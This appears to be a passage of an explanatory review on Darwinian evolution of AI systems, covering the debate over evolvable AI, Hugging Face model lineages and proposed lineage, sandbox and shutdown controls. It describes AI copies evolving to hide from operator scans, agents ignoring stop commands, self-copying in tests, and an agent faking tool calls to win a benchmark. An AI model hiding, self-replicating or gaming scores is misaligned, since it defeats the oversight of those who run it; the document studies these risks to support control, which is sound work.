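They cannot establish how strongly deployed agents face the same pressures, since the researchers chose both the payoffs and the copying rule. Multiplying every payoff in a game by ten leaves the players' best choices unchanged, but under the copying rule above, without rescaling, it would widen a payoff gap from 0.2 to 2 and raise the chance of copying from 55% to 88%. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compares such an evolutionary model with how language models actually play. As payoffs grew, defection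 became more dominant in the evolutionary model, while the language models cooperated more.

Language models also behave in ways that payoffs do not explain. In the study by Huynh and colleagues, four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk to avert. Telling them that only their own money mattered sharply reduced these contributions for three of the four. The wording of a prompt may therefore change the mixture of strategies with which a simulation begins.

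Cooperation varies with the model and with which agents interact. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), successive generations of GPT-4o agents converged on mutual defection in a donation game, while cooperation rose slightly among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents. That experiment had no neutral condition, so biased rewriting may explain some of the change. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* found that cooperation among 50 GPT-4o agents lasted through 100 generations of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but its stability depended heavily on the network connecting them.

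Group size can affect agents' behavior even without selection. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint et al. (2026) report that interaction can magnify or reverse the preferences of individual models, and that these effects do not change steadily with the number of agents. A deployed system may therefore get worse as it grows without selecting for selfish agents.

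Willis and colleagues assume that users copy whatever earns more, and leave out brand loyalty and switching costs. Their agents also cannot communicate or build reputations. An operator applying such results to a real service would need records of which configurations users copied and how much each agent's success depended on the agents around it.

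## The dispute over who controls the copying of AI components

In a search such as AlphaEvolve's, people write the test and control the program that does the copying. In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that AI systems may soon evolve without such control. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think this is further off. They argue that people select AI systems much as they breed dogs, and that such selection need not produce selfish systems.

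### What makes AI evolvable

The PNAS paper *Evolvable AI* applies the term to systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution, according to the abstract on The Living Library. It describes two ways this could happen. In the breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In the ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment without human control, as it did when parasites appeared in Tierra.

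Most searches over prompts and code fit the breeder scenario, but *Evolvable AI* treats the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) as a step towards the ecosystem scenario because its agents also improve their own ability to code. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry objects that human designers chose the benchmarks that largely determine which agents have offspring. The DGM's agents could change neither the tasks nor the rule for choosing parents, which supports his objection. The objection is weaker for the hyperagents that could rewrite that rule, though people still set their tasks.

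Evolving AI could do harm without being more intelligent than people. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence. It also argues that AI could evolve faster than organisms because AI can pass on what it has learned and improve by design instead of relying on random mutations. Population Based Training and GEPA already do both under human control.

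A major transition in evolution is a rare change in how information passes between generations. Some transitions also create a new unit of selection, as when single cells joined into bodies that reproduce as wholes. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts seven or eight transitions in nearly four billion years. Szathmáry warns of another, in which evolvable AI replaces or dominates humans.

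### Why imperfect control selects for escape

*Evolvable AI* argues that any imperfect control on reproduction selects most strongly for ways to evade it. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics for the same reason.

Suppose 10,000 unauthorised copies of an agent are running, and an operator scans for them every week. Each scan removes 99% of ordinary copies but only half the copies of a rare variant that hides better. By the next scan, each survivor has become ten copies.

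| | Ordinary copies | Hiding copies | Share that hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first scan | 9,990 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Before the second | 999 | 50 | 5% |
| Before the third | 100 | 250 | 71% |
| Before the fourth | 10 | 1,250 | 99% |

The operator would see the total fall from 10,000 to 350 and then start to rise. Without the scans, the hiding variant would have stayed at 0.1% of the population, because both kinds copy themselves at the same rate.

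The argument requires copies to inherit the ability to hide. If they escaped only by luck, the survivors would be no harder to find next time. In this example each survivor leaves ten copies, so an imperfect scan would still reduce the numbers of every variant if it removed more than 90% of each. But a scan that is good enough now may fail against a later variant, which is a reason to prevent unauthorised copying from starting.

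Boudry accepts that attempts to stamp out self-copying agents would favour the hardiest, but he expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe. Computer viruses and antivirus software have competed for decades without either side winning for good. This history is weaker evidence for his view than it seems, because most computer viruses do not vary as they spread. Boudry and Friederich make the same point in *The Selfish Machine?*, where they class such viruses as a marginal case of natural selection. An agent that rewrites its own prompts would have a source of variation that most viruses lack.

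### The earlier argument from competition

The debate began with *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), which argues that AI development will meet Lewontin's three conditions even if no agents escape and companies remain nominally in charge. Hendrycks expects companies to adapt agents to different purposes, base new agents on earlier ones, and copy those that succeed.

Competition then determines which agents succeed. A company that checks every decision its agent makes will be slower than a rival that does not, so companies will gradually hand over more decisions. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, and will generally do better. Hendrycks calls a trait selfish if it helps an agent spread at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends this. Even if some developers build altruistic agents, he expects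 less altruistic ones to outcompete them.

How strongly this applies depends on the penalties. Suppose breaking a rule earns an agent's owner an extra 20, with a 10% chance of a fine. If the fine is 150, rule-breaking gains 5 on average, and companies that copy the most profitable agents will spread it. If the fine is 250, it loses 5 on average, and the same competition works against it. Hendrycks acknowledges this and proposes regulation as one remedy, but he doubts that such measures will keep up with agents that can hide what they do.

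### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks uses two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions cover any process in which inherited differences affect reproduction, including dog breeding. The expectation that selection will produce selfishness comes from a narrower meaning, in which nobody guides the selection. Dog breeders, by contrast, have favoured meek and obedient dogs, and have often killed aggressive ones or kept them from breeding.

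In their account, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. A population that is domesticated in this sense can still be dangerous. An army could breed lethal AI systems while fully controlling which ones it copied, just as people have bred fighting dogs.

Competition does not always favor dangerous products. Air travel became safer while airlines competed, because passengers, regulators and courts punished airlines for accidents. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than air travel because it has many more uses and its workings are opaque. They reply that breeders worked for centuries without understanding genes, though their crops sometimes became poisonous.

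They also use Godfrey-Smith's idea that processes can be more or less Darwinian. Evolution becomes less Darwinian as designers guide it and as new systems borrow from many sources instead of inheriting from a few parents. Natural selection then "loses traction", in their words. This is plausible for whole systems but may be wrong for their parts, because borrowing can let a part spread independently of the systems that carry it, as blocks of code do in genetic programming.

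### Many breeders or an ecosystem

Control over copying is weakest when a developer publishes a model's weights. *Evolvable AI* argues that this situation resembles ecology more than husbandry, because the model is easy to copy and modify, and many people affect which versions spread. Even if the original developer selects for obedience, a later platform may select for engagement, or a criminal may select for the ability to evade filters.

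Boudry answered in a PNAS letter, *Domesticated, not feral* (July 2026), which condensed his longer essay. He compares open models to crops and dogs, which thousands of people bred without a central plan. These people wanted different things, so they produced many breeds rather than one dangerous type. If someone breeds an agent to deceive customers, he argues, the harm comes from that person's intentions, not from blind evolution.

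The breeder and ecosystem scenarios combine two kinds of control that can come apart:

| | People do the copying | Agents copy themselves |
|---|---|---|
| **People set the criteria** | AlphaEvolve | an agent starts its own helpers, and a company keeps those that finish their tasks |
| **Nobody sets the criteria** | users imitate whichever agents earn most | Tierra |

The lower left case is a problem for the comparison with dog breeding. In the large groups that Willis and colleagues simulated, users made every copying decision, yet selfish agents took over and left everyone worse off. Boudry and Friederich accept that markets can produce outcomes nobody intended, but they do not think this amounts to blind selection for selfishness. The simulation shows that selection by users can favour selfish behaviour when agents share a resource. It does not show whether open models compete in this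 way.

### Does selecting for ability weaken control?

*Evolvable AI* raises another objection to the comparison with livestock. Farmers selected for traits such as the taste of milk, which had little effect on whether they could control the animals. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may help a system deceive people or escape.

Boudry offers chess computers as a counterexample. Developers have selected chess programs for strength for decades. The programs now far surpass human grandmasters but are no harder to control. He thinks a drive to dominate has to come from deliberate programming or from many generations of blind selection.

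The chess example shows that ability and control need not conflict, but it does not cover abilities that are useful for escaping, such as finding flaws in software. Selection reduces control when the variants with higher scores are also harder to control. Suppose a search keeps the better half of its coding agents. If the agents it keeps ignore a stop command 4% of the time and the others do so 2% of the time, the average rises from 3% to 4%, even though nobody selected for disobedience. If both halves ignore it 3% of the time, the average does not change.

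A developer who measured this could add obedience to the score. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) points out a limit to this remedy. As systems become more complex, evaluators have to judge them by their behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. If an agent fails dangerously once in 10,000 uses, a test of 1,000 uses will miss the failure about 90% of the time. At a million uses a day, the agent would fail about 100 times daily.

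In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that dog breeders also judged animals by their appearance and behaviour. This answers the claim that breeding without understanding the inner workings is new, but it doesn't address the problem of rare failures. A breeder who misses a dangerous trait in one dog can remove that dog, whereas a company may run thousands of copies of the same agent at once.

### What the two sides share

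The reply appeals to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that delay can also do harm, citing countries that burned more fossil fuel because they feared nuclear power. However, he is open to regulating AI to guard against unacceptable risks.

Müller and colleagues disagree more sharply with Boudry about deception. They argue that it could give agents leverage over people, whether it evolved or emerged in training. Boudry says language models only appear to deceive, because a deployed model's success in deceiving someone does not affect whether models like it spread. Inside an evolutionary search, however, deception can affect which agents reproduce. For example, the DGM agent that hid its fake tool calls received the top score, which would have given it a better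 chance of having offspring. But people caught it, so the deception did not build up over generations, which Boudry would require for a Darwinian account.

In tests, AI systems have copied themselves, sometimes without being explicitly asked. Müller and colleagues say this makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible, though they do not attribute the copying to evolution.

Both sides accept that natural selection can act on software and that its results depend on who controls reproduction. Both think that agents reproducing without supervision would be dangerous, and Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. They disagree about whether current methods are leading towards such agents. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, notes that domestication can reverse even though it can make organisms less fit for the wild.

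### Model families on Hugging Face

Some of this dispute can be measured, because developers publish models and often record which earlier model they modified. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, had more than 2 million public models in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million of these in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. One family began with a model from IBM and grew to 147 models over five generations. Only two of the original model's 18 direct descendants had descendants of their own.

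The researchers compared the descriptive data attached to each model, such as its licence, languages and task. Models in the same family resembled one another more than random pairs did. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were more alike, on average, than either was to that parent. Independent random changes would produce the opposite pattern, so the descendants must tend to change in the same direction. Part of the difference may arise because the siblings' data share a tag naming the parent, which the parent's own data lack.

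Three traits show the direction of change:

- **Licences.** About 15% of 320,065 recorded descendants had a different licence from their parent. The changes mostly ran from restrictive licences to more permissive ones.
- **Languages.** Original models often supported many languages, while their descendants tended to list fewer, most often English.
- **Documentation.** A parent's description was on average about twice as long as its descendant's, and descendants more often used automatically generated text.

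The change in licences is evidence that developers lose some control once they release a model. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the same terms. Yet when the licence changed on descendants of Gemma models, the new one most often lacked those terms. A licence is only a label, though, and the study did not measure whether models lose safe behaviour in the same way.

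These findings show descent with directed change but not selection, because the same trend can arise in two ways. Suppose 50 models have restrictive licences and 50 have permissive.

| | Change without selection | Selection without change |
|---|---|---|
| Descendants of each restrictive model | 2 | 1.4 |
| Descendants of each permissive model | 2 | 2.6 |
| Restrictive models' descendants that become permissive | 30% | 0% |
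| Permissive share in the next generation | 65% | 65% |

The mix of licences among models can change because developers change the licence when they modify a model, or because they prefer to modify models with permissive licences. Laufer and colleagues measured changes between parent models and their descendants, which belong to the transmission term of the Price equation, not the selection term. They hypothesise that market pressure and developers' habits explain the trends.

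*Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) comes closer to measuring success, using the same data to study models that handle both images and text. Of the recorded cases in which one such model was fine-tuned from another, 28% had the same parent, and 49% had one of the three most common parents. The ability was also strongly heritable. About 66% of the models fine-tuned from an image-and-text model could also handle both, compared with 0.2% of those fine-tuned from a text-generation model.

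Selection requires unequal success and heritable traits, but finding both does not prove that it occurred. A model may have many descendants because it came out early or because its developer was famous. To show that a trait helped, researchers would have to compare models that were similar in these respects but differed in the trait. They would also need better records, since about 60% of image-and-text models had no recorded parent. Some of these were new, but others may have had unlisted parents.

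### Proposed controls

*Evolvable AI* recommends, above all, that people keep central control over the reproduction of AI systems. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research describes the required control as "absolute and complete". A company can control copies on its own servers, but nobody can centrally control weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators first need a way to tell when a system has become evolvable, and they propose assessing five properties. For example, a furniture shop might run 20 copies of a customer-service agent, each of which rewrites its own prompt every night using the day's conversations. Each month, staff replace the five worst-rated prompts with copies of the five best.

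| Property | In the shop's agent | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Creating new copies without supervision | only staff can start a copy | no |
| Changes that persist and pass to copies | the rewritten prompt stays in use and staff copy it | yes |
| A source of variation | each copy rewrites its own prompt | yes |
| Selection pressure | customer ratings decide which prompts staff copy | yes |
| Access to the outside world | email and the order database, but no cloud account | limited |

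This is evolution in the breeder scenario, because a prompt is copied only if the staff copy it. It could still go wrong, for example if customers gave high ratings to agents that promised refunds the shop would not pay.

Suppose the shop gives the agents a cloud account and lets each one start a helper with the same prompt whenever its queue is long. The first property is now present and the fifth is stronger. An agent whose prompt makes it answer slowly will have longer queues and start more helpers, which creates more copies of that prompt. If agents start helpers faster than the staff remove badly rated prompts, slow service can spread even though nobody wants it. The assessment would identify the two changes that caused this.

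It is less clear how regulators should use the result. Most of the systems that evolve prompts or agents have inheritance, variation and selection, so those three properties alone would flag a great deal of ordinary research. Rana and Singh do not say how many properties should trigger controls, or how strong each must be. Their thresholds for release are instead rules for the system:

- An agent must not obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision.
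- It must run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can affect.
- An independent system must log its high-risk actions.
- It must pass shutdown tests that the developers specified in advance.
- Each variant must carry a digital signature that the operator can revoke.

The first rule would have prevented the shop's second arrangement. Signatures would let the shop's servers reject any prompt that staff had not approved, but they would not stop someone from running a stolen copy elsewhere.

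Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact systems to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools, model merges and other inherited parts. If the shop found a harmful instruction in a prompt from March, it could use the records to find every prompt descended from it, even those that no longer shared its wording. The records would not show which descendants still behaved badly, so the shop would have to test them all or revoke the whole lineage, including any useful changes made since March.

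### Which controls researchers have tested

Rana and Singh propose their assessment and thresholds without supporting data. In *Evolutionary AI Control*, Cadotte (2026) studies limits on reproduction in mathematical models, not in deployed systems.

Some of the components have been tried on a smaller scale. The DGM's lineage records helped expose a cheating agent, and locked scoring code prevented tampering in *RewardHackingAgents*. In each case, though, one group of researchers ran all the variants. Developers on Hugging Face record a model's parents voluntarily, and the gaps in the data suggest that lineage records would have to be automatic.

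Revocation would be fairly easy to test in a closed search. Researchers could plant a harmless but recognisable flaw in one early prompt, let agents copy and rewrite that prompt for 20 rounds, and then revoke its recorded descendants. If the flaw still appeared in any of the remaining prompts, it must have spread by an unrecorded route, such as one agent reading another's notes.
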